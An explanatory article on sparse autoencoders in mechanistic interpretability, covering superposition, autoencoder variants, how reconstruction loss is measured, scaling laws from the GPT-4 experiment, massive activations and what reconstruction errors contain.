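# Information loss in sparse autoencoders, and whether to interpret a network's activations or its weights

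## Activations, weights and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to help interpret a larger one. It takes the lists of numbers that the larger network produces while processing text and rewrites each list as a sum of a few learned directions, in the hope that a person can name each direction. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as the most popular way to break a network into parts without labels chosen in advance, and lists eight limitations of it. Two of them are easy to confuse. One is that the rewriting loses information, and the other is that it describes the numbers that flow through a network rather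 than the computation that acts on them.

### A layer and what passes through it

The basic step of a neural network multiplies a vector x by a matrix W and then applies a simple nonlinear function, or nonlinearity. A common one is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if x has two coordinates and W has the rows (0, 10) and (1, 0), the multiplication gives ten times the second coordinate of x, followed by the first coordinate. For x = (1.0, 0.2), the layer outputs (2, 1). For x = (1.0, −0.2), it outputs (0, 1), because the ReLU sets the −2 to zero.

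The vectors x and y = ReLU(Wx) are activations, which change with the input. The four entries of W are weights, also called parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed for every input. An activation is the state of the network at one point in its processing of one token (a word or a piece of a word), and the weights determine what happens to that state next.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, combines many such layers. For each token it keeps one long vector, the residual stream, which all the layers share. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in, so the vector at any depth is a running sum. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, and the layers between them, known as MLPs, work on each token separately. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes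 that anything a layer writes stays in the vector until a later layer adds a component that cancels it. Most experiments on SAEs replace the shared vector at one depth with an approximation and run the remaining layers on it. Whatever the approximation drops is then missing for every later layer that would have read it from that vector.

### Superposition

Researchers need autoencoders because the coordinates of the shared vector don't each stand for one property of the text. Single neurons in language models seldom correspond to one recognisable property and often respond to several unrelated ones. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network gives its features (the properties it represents and uses) overlapping directions, so that it can represent more of them than its activation has dimensions.

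Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to compress a synthetic list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a vector of learned offsets. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always nonzero stored the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were nonzero less often, the network stored more of them, along directions that were no longer all perpendicular.

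Shi and colleagues describe an even smaller case, with two features in a single dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder treats a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It fails only when both features are present, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature is present independently on 5% of inputs, both occur together on 0.25%, and the decoder recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Overlapping storage therefore loses little information when features are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear, but it causes interference, the false signal that one feature produces along the direction of another.

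Nobody has settled how far this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis, a working assumption behind SAEs, is true or merely useful.

### The autoencoder

Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions, so they cannot list the features of a network in superposition. An SAE can, because it has far more units than the activation has dimensions. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline (with shorter symbols here), it consists of two steps:

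z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset b from the activation x, multiplies by a matrix E with one row for each unit, adds a second offset c and sets negative values to zero. The result, z, gives the strength of each unit, or latent. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has one column of D, which is a direction in activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions in proportion to z. The columns form the dictionary. The term "latent" leaves open whether a unit corresponds to any feature of the network.

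Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. Without a penalty like this, the SAE could rebuild x from a dense mixture of latents that explains nothing. But the penalty can also make a latent too weak even when its direction is right. Suppose the direction is exactly right and the correct strength is 1. Training then minimises (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's strength. The minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the latent settles at 0.9.

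Gao and colleagues removed this shrinkage with a TopK autoencoder. Its encoder computes E(x − b), keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. The experimenter sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ. In large dictionaries, some latents also "die", meaning that they stop firing during training and never recover. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

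TopK gives every token the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to the whole batch, so that the number can vary between tokens. With an average of 32 latents per token and a batch of 1,000 tokens, their method would keep the 32,000 largest values in the batch. It reconstructed activations of the small language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. The JumpReLU variant instead has a learned threshold for each latent, and a penalty on how many latents fire rather than on how strongly they fire. All of these designs are trained to reconstruct the activation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead trained SAEs to minimise the difference between the network's output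 with the original activation and its output with the reconstruction in its place.

### Measuring the cost of a reconstruction

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. It measures how sparse an explanation is, and any accuracy figure has to be reported with it, because an SAE can reconstruct more of the activation when it is allowed to use more latents.

Explained variance measures how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations. It is one minus the ratio of the SAE's mean squared error to the mean squared error of always guessing the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and always guessing the average scores 0%.

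The rise in cross-entropy loss measures how much using the reconstruction x̂ worsens the network's predictions. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the actual next token. The experimenter runs the network on ordinary text, runs it again with x̂ in place of x, and takes the difference in loss. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens has fallen by about a tenth.

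The increase in loss when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation is hard to judge on its own. The older way to scale it is to compare it with the increase from setting the activation to zero. If a network's loss rises from 2.0 to 12.0 with the activation set to zero, but only to 2.2 with the reconstruction, the SAE has "recovered" 98% of the loss. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream damages a network so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores high. They propose measuring the pretraining compute recovered, which is the compute needed to train a network to a loss of 2.2, as a share of what the original network used. Loss falls more and more slowly during training, so the last 0.2 may have taken most of the compute. The same SAE could therefore score 98% on the first scale and 20% on the second. The second is more informative because it compares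 the damaged network with a working one rather than a broken one.

The rise in loss can also change while explained variance stays nearly the same. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, raising the SAEs' target L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on explained variance but generally brought the network's performance closer to the original. The later layers evidently used the small amount of variance that the additional latents explained.

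### Three meanings of "losing information"

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The dictionary has three directions of length one, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only one latent can be active. The activation x = (1.0, 0.2) has overlaps of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.76 with these directions, so the best choice is the first latent at strength 1.0, which gives the reconstruction (1, 0). The reconstruction keeps 1.00 of x's squared length of 1.04, or 96%.

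In one sense, the SAE has lost 4%, because that share of the squared length is missing from x̂. For a single vector, this share is the counterpart of unexplained variance.

Whether the missing 0.2 can be recovered from the latents depends on the other activations in the data. If (1.0, 0.0) also occurs, both vectors produce the same latents, and no classifier given only the latents can distinguish them. If the second coordinate is always a fifth of the first, the 0.2 can be recovered by dividing the first latent by five, although the reconstruction still lacks it. Researchers test whether information is missing from the latents with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from the latents. With shrinkage, a latent that is always a tenth too weak makes the reconstruction inaccurate, but a probe can correct the error by multiplying the latent by a constant.

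How much the lost 4% affects the output depends on the next layer. If that layer computes ten times the second coordinate, its output falls from 2 to 0. If it reads only the first coordinate, its output stays at 1. Inspecting x and x̂ can't reveal which of these layers comes next. Even if a probe could work out the 0.2 from the latents, the layer that uses the second coordinate would still output 0, because it receives x̂ and applies the same fixed weights as before.

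In real networks, the variance along a direction can overstate or understate its effect on the output. Braun and colleagues found a direction with very high variance around which an ordinary SAE placed 593 latents and one version of their end-to-end SAE placed two. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the network's output, at least after the first token. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report in which Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept into a part built from directions to which the network's output is sensitive, and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 6 to 7% of the variance. Exchanging it for the corresponding part of another concept brought the second concept into the network's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for exchanging the remainder. The experiment used a proprietary model, and Shi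 and colleagues found no replication. It did not test whether an SAE would have dropped the small part, but it suggests that an SAE that explains, for example, 96% of the variance could still miss something with a large effect on the output.

### Two criticisms

The first criticism of SAEs is that their reconstructions lose information that affects the network's outputs. When researchers replace the original activations with the reconstructions, the network gets worse at predicting text. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that the latents may not be faithful enough to the network they are supposed to explain.

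The second criticism would apply even if the error were zero. The weights, together with the nonlinearities and the rest of the architecture, implement the network's mechanisms, and activations are the inputs and outputs of those mechanisms. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the statistics of the activation vectors, from features of the model, which the network uses in its computations. They argue that a method that looks at one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations.

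Better reconstruction does not solve this problem. Suppose again that the second coordinate is always a fifth of the first. One layer computes ten times the second coordinate, and another computes twice the first. On all the data, both layers receive the same activations and produce the same outputs, so perfect SAEs before and after each layer would give the same account of both. But the layers' weights differ, so on the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data, the first layer outputs 0 and the second outputs 2. In Shi and colleagues' terms, a reconstruction is a functional substitute if the network's behaviour is preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activation. That does not make it mechanistically faithful, which would require it to predict what happens under changes it was not fitted to. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active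 latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly without revealing any structure, simply by having a direction for each.

The first criticism, that information is lost, also applies to methods that interpret the layer's computation. Transcoders learn a sparse replacement for a whole layer, and parameter decomposition splits the weights into components, only a few of which should matter on any one input. Both try to capture what the layer does, but both leave something out on each input. If a later layer needed what was left out, the output changes, as it did in the earlier example when the 0.2 was lost.

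## How much of GPT-4's performance a 16-million-latent autoencoder lost

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to estimate, in terms of training compute, how much performance a frontier model loses when its activations are replaced with an autoencoder's reconstructions. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations and then ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

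### The experiment

The activations came from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They trained the autoencoder on 40 billion tokens of text, cut into stretches of 64 tokens. Before passing an activation to the autoencoder, they subtracted the mean of its coordinates and scaled it to length one, so that every token counted equally. With their measures against dead latents, only 7% of the 16 million were dead at the end of training. They contrast this with an earlier 34-million-latent autoencoder from Anthropic, in which only 12 million latents were alive.

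With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the pretraining compute. The last improvements in a model's loss take most of the compute, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost nine-tenths of what it could do. Still, the 16 million latents left out something that GPT-4's later layers use. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train this autoencoder to convergence, which may explain some of the shortfall. But they replaced activations at only one layer. Explaining the whole network would require reconstructions at many layers, and the errors would probably accumulate.

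The figure is also based on every latent, whether or not people can understand it. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues explained latents with simple token patterns, then replaced the latents' actual strengths with the strengths those patterns predicted. At best, the network then did better than a model that predicts each token from only the previous one, but most of what the autoencoder had reconstructed remained unexplained. Token patterns are crude explanations, so better ones might recover more.

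### Why the same loss can look small

On the older scale, which compares the reconstruction with setting the activation to zero, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. A made-up example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose a network's loss is 2.7, and it rises to 10 when the layer's activations are set to zero but only to 3.0 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction has then recovered 7.0 of the 7.3 increase, or 96%. If zeroing had raised the loss to 20 instead, the same reconstruction would score 98%.

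To convert the rise of 0.3 into compute, suppose also that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Training a model to a loss of 3.0 then takes (2.7/3.0)^20, or about 12%, of the compute needed to reach 2.7. The rise is small compared with the damage from deleting a layer's activations, but lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.7 by training would take about eight times as much compute.

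The compute scale also has a weakness, because it depends on the shape of the training curve. With an exponent of −0.1 instead of −0.05, the same rise in loss would correspond to 35% of the compute. Gao and colleagues did not report GPT-4's loss or the curve behind their conversion, so outsiders can't check the 10% figure.

### What a larger dictionary can fix

An obvious response is to add latents. Gao and colleagues trained many smaller autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a formula, or scaling law, for their error. The error here is the share of variance left unexplained, n is the number of latents and k is the number active on each token:

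error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With k fixed at 128, this simplifies to about 2.14 n^(−0.22) + 0.18. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, by about 14% with each doubling. The 0.18 doesn't depend on n, and so no number of latents would remove it. It is called the irreducible error. The coefficients give these errors for other sizes:

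| Active latents (k) | 100,000 latents | 10 million latents | 1 billion latents | Irreducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 43% | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| 128 | 35% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| 512 | 28% | 19% | 17% | 16% |

Gao and colleagues plotted this fit for dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so the columns for 10 million and 1 billion are extrapolations. If these extrapolations are roughly right, increasing the dictionary from 100,000 latents to 10 million removes about a third of the error, and increasing it further to 1 billion removes much less.

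Adding latents helps most when the autoencoder misses features because it has too few latents to represent them. It also helps more when more latents can be active at once, which is why the values in the table's rows fall at different rates. With k fixed, as larger autoencoders reduced the reconstruction error, the increase in GPT-2 Small's loss shrank along a smooth power law.

But the compute needed to train an autoencoder grows quickly with the number of latents, n. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to reach convergence grew as about n^0.65. Ten times as many latents therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens, and each token takes about ten times as much compute, so training takes about 45 times as much compute. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added.

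Raising k, the number of latents active per token, takes less compute, but it reduces the sparsity that was supposed to make the explanation readable. In autoencoders with 512 active latents trained on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, many latents fired on a large share of tokens and were noticeably harder to interpret.

A larger dictionary can even perform worse than a smaller one. He and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionaries restored the network's performance less reliably at the same L0. The researchers suggest that the extra latents split broad, stable features into narrower, less consistent ones, but they did not test this.

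### What the irreducible error might be

Gao and colleagues had not expected an irreducible error, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly. They included the term because the formula fitted much worse without it. The term therefore describes how the error levels off over the sizes they could train, not a limit that holds at every size. Its value is also uncertain, since a separate fit of error against the compute used to train the autoencoder put it at 9%, well below any value in the table.

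They explain this by saying that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure. As an extreme case, they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. The error fell as n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, compared with about n^(−0.26) on real activations from GPT-2 Small. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents on the real activations and about 33 million times as many on the noise. If part of an activation behaves like noise, adding latents soon stops noticeably reducing the error on that part, but the network may still use it.

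*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives two other reasons why autoencoders might miss structure. Activations may contain a huge number of very rare features, in which case more latents would eventually help. Or the autoencoder's assumptions may be wrong, for example because some features are not single directions. A feature that takes values along a curve or surface is called a feature manifold.

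Suppose, as the simplest case, that the network represents the day of the week as a point on a circle, and that the autoencoder can use only one active latent to reconstruct it. With eight evenly spaced latents to choose from, it loses 5% of the squared length on average. Doubling them to sixteen cuts this error to 1.3%, about a quarter as much. On the surface of a sphere, which has two dimensions, doubling the latents would only halve the error, and in higher dimensions it would help even less. The autoencoder could instead reconstruct the circle exactly by combining two active latents, but that would leave one fewer for everything else on that token.

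Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in real networks in *The Geometric Wall*. They fitted scaling laws to 844 public autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. The rate at which extra latents reduced the error varied between layers, and the geometry of each layer's activations predicted that rate better than depth alone. In a controlled experiment with 150 synthetic manifolds, a manifold's number of dimensions determined how fast the error fell, and its curvature determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size.

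The evidence about the floor itself is more limited. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, too few to estimate a floor, so Zaher and colleagues could estimate floors at only a handful of layers. At those layers, the floors followed the order predicted from the geometry. This supports the view that some of the remaining error comes from using straight directions to approximate curved structures. It doesn't show how much of GPT-4's error comes from this, because the GPT-4 law was fitted at one layer of a different model.

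### Open autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

Since the GPT-4 experiment, public autoencoders have become available for many more layers and models, but they have not grown larger. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest autoencoders have about a million latents, a sixteenth as many as the GPT-4 autoencoder, and are available for only four layers of each model. Target L0 values range from 10 to 150. After ordinary training, McDougall and colleagues tuned a few of the autoencoders to preserve the network's predictions as well as its activations.

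The loss depends on the layer. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, He and colleagues found that reconstructions of the residual stream at the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance. Reconstructions just after those layers did much worse, then gradually improved with depth. But in GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the damage grew with depth. A figure for one layer, including the 10% for GPT-4, may therefore be a poor guide to the loss at other layers.

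### Massive activations

Massive activations also make many of the explained-variance figures less reliable. These are a few enormous values that language models often produce at certain coordinates and tokens, especially the first token of a text. They help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attention layers can attend to when no other token has useful information. Gao and colleagues noticed that, in most layers of GPT-2 Small, the first token's activation vector was over ten times as long as those of other tokens. Autoencoders reconstructed it very accurately by the usual measure, but replacing it with its reconstruction hurt the model more than doing the same at other tokens.

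Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out what this does to explained variance. Massive activations lie mostly along one direction, which is then the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most. In the middle layers of the models they studied, PC1 accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If w is PC1's share, the total unexplained variance is

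total error = w × (error along PC1) + (1 − w) × (error outside PC1)

An autoencoder reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the error outside PC1 is about the total error divided by 1 − w. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888% and the total error is 0.037%, so an autoencoder that explains 99.96% of the total variance misses about 33% (0.037 / 0.112) of the variance outside PC1.

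The table gives their measurements for five models, with the rise in cross-entropy loss in natural-logarithm units.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total unexplained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
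| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Gemma-2-9B has by far the largest total error but the smallest rise in loss, so total explained variance is a poor guide when comparing models. Delisle and Tan trained the autoencoders on Wikipedia text at one middle layer, with four latents per dimension and 64 active on each token. These results are for small autoencoders, and can't be compared with GPT-4's 10% without a training curve for each model.

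This problem doesn't affect the 10% figure, which is based on the network's loss rather than explained variance. It probably has little effect on the GPT-4 scaling laws either, because Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length, which removes most of the imbalance. Delisle and Tan tested OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, which used the same scaling, and found that the error outside PC1 was 1.03 times the total error on the scaled activations, compared with 10.9 times on the original ones. Gemma Scope 2 instead multiplied all activations by one constant, which doesn't change how large massive activations are relative to the rest, and its median ratio was 2.1.

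### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Massive activations also distort which latents an autoencoder learns. Suppose an activation is (6, 0, 0), which lies entirely along PC1. One latent with direction (1, 0, 0) can reconstruct it at strength 6. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can also reconstruct it, each at strength 5, because their second coordinates cancel. The pair (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) works in the same way. All three solutions have zero error, so the reconstruction loss of a TopK autoencoder that can use two latents doesn't favor any of them.

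Delisle and Tan prove this in general for signals along one direction (rank-one signals). With at least three dimensions, four latents and two of them active, infinitely many TopK autoencoders reconstruct such a signal perfectly, and two of these autoencoders can use arbitrarily dissimilar directions. The proof covers a signal on its own, while real activations contain much else. Still, each of the ten models had between 38 and 106 latents that jointly reconstructed PC1, and these latents almost never reappeared when training started from a different random seed.

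These arbitrary latents can look like the most important ones. When both latents in the pair are active at strength 5, removing one changes the reconstruction from (6, 0, 0) to (3, 4, 0) or (3, −4, 0). This halves the signal and adds a large value along a direction where the original activation had none. Ranking latents by the damage from removing them will therefore put such latents at the top. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no close match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

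The old penalty on the latents' strengths would have favoured the single latent, which has a total strength of 6, over the pairs, which each have a total of 10. TopK dropped the penalty to avoid shrinkage, which also removed this preference. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty back to TopK on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that reappeared in other runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

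The main remedy is to subtract the first principal component (PC1) from each activation, train the autoencoder on the rest, and add the exact component back before the network continues. In the models where top-ranked latents had been unusually unstable, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 now reappeared across runs. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside PC1 fell from 33.0% to 21.8%, and the increase in loss shrank from 0.115 to 0.065. This is partly because the standard autoencoder had been using about 63 of its 64 active latents on PC1 whenever a massive activation occurred.

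Copying PC1 across unchanged reduced the error outside PC1 by only 0.8% to 4.9% of its previous value in every model except Qwen-2.5-7B, and at least a tenth of the variance outside PC1 remained unexplained in every model. It also leaves the autoencoder with no explanation of a component that the network needs. Using more latents was not an adequate replacement for copying PC1. In GPT-2, doubling the number of latents reduced the error outside PC1 from 14.9% to 13.1%, and doubling the number of active latents reduced it to 11.3%, but in both cases the autoencoder still used more than 60 latents to reconstruct a single direction.

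## What reconstruction errors contain and why they change a model's output

Explained variance depends only on the length of an SAE's errors, but their effect on the model's output also depends on their direction. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors change the output more than random errors of the same length.

### Reconstructions against random errors

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 Small first with their SAE reconstructions and then with points at the same distance from the original activations but in random directions. Gurnee did this at one layer at a time, using 2 million tokens of text. Joseph Bloom had trained the SAEs on the residual stream, using about 25,000 latents and the older penalty on the latents' strengths.

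Gurnee used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the predictions changed. It is the average of log(p/q) over the tokens that the network might predict, weighted by p, where p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after the replacement. It can detect changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose a network gives 20% to the correct token, 60% to a second token and 20% to a third. If the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities, the loss on the correct token stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.44.

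At every layer, the reconstructions changed the predictions more than the random points did, with an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. The loss also rose two to four times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so the difference was not due to a few bad tokens.

Shrinkage did not explain the gap. When Gurnee kept an activation's direction and changed only its length to match the reconstruction's, the predictions hardly changed. Stretching the reconstruction to the activation's length slightly increased the damage. Another possible cause was that SAE errors on neighbouring tokens resemble each other and add up, while random errors cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, the 32nd in each text. The reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as the random point, both on that token and on the next, with one exception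 at layer 11.

The gap varied widely between tokens. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, some did about as much damage as the average random point and others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers. Rare tokens were no worse on average than common ones. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the attention layers of GPT-2 Small, where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Gurnee had expected this, because replacing one layer's output changes much less than replacing the running sum of all earlier layers.

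### Whether random directions are a fair comparison

Random errors may be too mild a baseline for judging SAE errors. Gurnee suggested imagining a 1,000-dimensional space in which most activations lie within 500 dimensions and the other 500 have little effect on the network's output. A random error has about half its squared length in those other dimensions, while an SAE error of the same size stays within the 500 that matter. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the squared length of the part that affects the output, so the SAE error would increase it about twice as much, even if its direction within the 500 dimensions were random.

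A commenter on Gurnee's post argued that the large effect could even be a good sign. On this view, later layers respond to an activation's components along many particular directions and filter out small components to cope with interference. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 typically changes the component along any one direction by only about 0.36, which the network might filter out as noise. An SAE that had learned the right directions but gave them the wrong strengths would concentrate all its error in a few components and change some of them a lot. Gurnee found the argument plausible but replied that it predicts unusually high damage from every reconstruction, whereas many had done no more damage than an average random point.

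Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with errors that look more like real activations. An earlier attempt by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had moved the activation x towards another activation x′. This was too harsh, because moving a tenth of the way also weakens every feature of x by a tenth. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved x along the difference between two vectors unrelated to it. In one version these were real activations, and in the other they were random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

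With these baselines, most of the gap closed. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, reconstructions from SAEs with different L0 values changed the predictions about as much as the new baselines did at the same distance. The match was looser at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. The two versions of the baseline gave nearly the same results, which suggests that random errors had seemed so harmless mainly because they did not reflect how activations vary.

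This counters the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their length. But an error no more harmful than a typical shift between activations can still seriously degrade the model's output. An ideal SAE would do better by making its errors in the directions to which the network is least sensitive. Ordinary training doesn't favor these directions, because it penalizes errors equally in every direction.

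### Training on the output

Braun and colleagues addressed this by training end-to-end SAEs to preserve the network's output, as measured by KL divergence, so training penalizes an error only if it affects the output. Suppose an end-to-end SAE can use only one active latent for the earlier activation (1.0, 0.2), and the next layer only computes ten times the second coordinate. The SAE can then use the direction (0, 1) at strength 0.2. The reconstruction (0, 0.2) misses 96% of the squared length, but the layer still outputs 2.

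End-to-end SAEs preserve more of the network's performance than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents. However, they usually have large reconstruction errors, and they may produce the right output through a different computation from the original network's. Suppose the network's output is twice an activation's first coordinate plus ten times its second. The activation (1, 0.2) gives 2 + 2 = 4. The reconstruction (2, 0) also gives 4, but all of it comes from the first coordinate. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues added a second version that also penalises errors in the activations of later layers. If a later layer stores the two contributions separately, this version would penalise changing them from 2 and 2 to 4 and 0.

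Lee and Heimersheim tested both versions at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. They moved activations in the direction of the SAE's error, continuing past the actual error's length. The output changed little up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The errors of end-to-end SAEs apparently lie in directions where even quite large errors have little effect on the output.

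Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along latents that were inactive in the text. They expected end-to-end latents to affect the output more than others, but this did not happen. With about 30 active latents per token, the simpler end-to-end version had the weakest effect of the three types. They suspect that its latents point more evenly in all directions, including those to which the network is less sensitive. They also caution that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more performance at that L0.

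One way to train on the output with less compute is to train an ordinary SAE first and tune it afterwards, as McDougall and colleagues did for a few of the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders. In *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) instead froze the SAE and tuned the language model around it to restore the original output. This removed 30% to 55% of the increase in loss caused by the SAE. But some of the repair then happens in the language model's weights, so the SAE describes a network slightly different from the original.

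### Predicting the error from the activation

Gurnee's test measures how an error affects the output, but not what the error contains. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error's contents by measuring how much of it a linear map could predict from the activation. "Dark matter" is their name for the variance that SAEs leave unexplained, though Shi and colleagues point out that the literature uses the term for several quantities.

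A linear map from the activation may predict only part of an SAE's error exactly. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and an SAE has one latent for the first, one for the second and none for the third. Only one latent can be active at a time. The error then always contains the third coordinate, which a linear map can copy from the activation. The error also contains whichever of the first two coordinates is smaller. No linear map can predict that part exactly, because doing so requires comparing the two coordinates.

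Engels and colleagues used 329 public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. On 150,000 of the activations, they fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error vector e from the activation x:

e ≈ Bx

They then tested the prediction on the other 97,000. B predicted about half of the error vector's variance, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Its accuracy fell as the SAEs got wider or used more active latents. Shrinkage can't account for this, because a prediction of shrinkage would just be a smaller copy of x, and the predicted errors pointed in a clearly different direction from x, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

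The length of the error was easier to predict. A linear probe for the squared length explained over 90% of the error norm according to the paper's abstract, and 70% to 95% of its variance according to the body, with worse results in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, generally did much worse, although token identity did better in the first few layers.

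Engels and colleagues interpret this as a sign of missing features. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length one and strengths of 3 and 2 whenever they are present. With both present, the squared length of their sum is 9 + 4 = 13, and with only the first it is 9. A linear probe that adds three times the first coordinate to twice the second gives the same values. So if the error is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that the SAE has not learned, a probe should predict its length well. But a probe could also predict a large error without any particular feature being missing, if SAEs reconstruct some kinds of text badly and the kind of text can be detected from the activation.

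SAEs of different sizes reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Engels and colleagues found that multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. Adding latents therefore reduces the error without much changing how it is distributed across tokens.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The linear part of the error is the prediction Bx, and the nonlinear part is the remainder. If an SAE leaves 20% of the activation's variance unexplained and B predicts half of that, each part amounts to 10% of the activation's variance.

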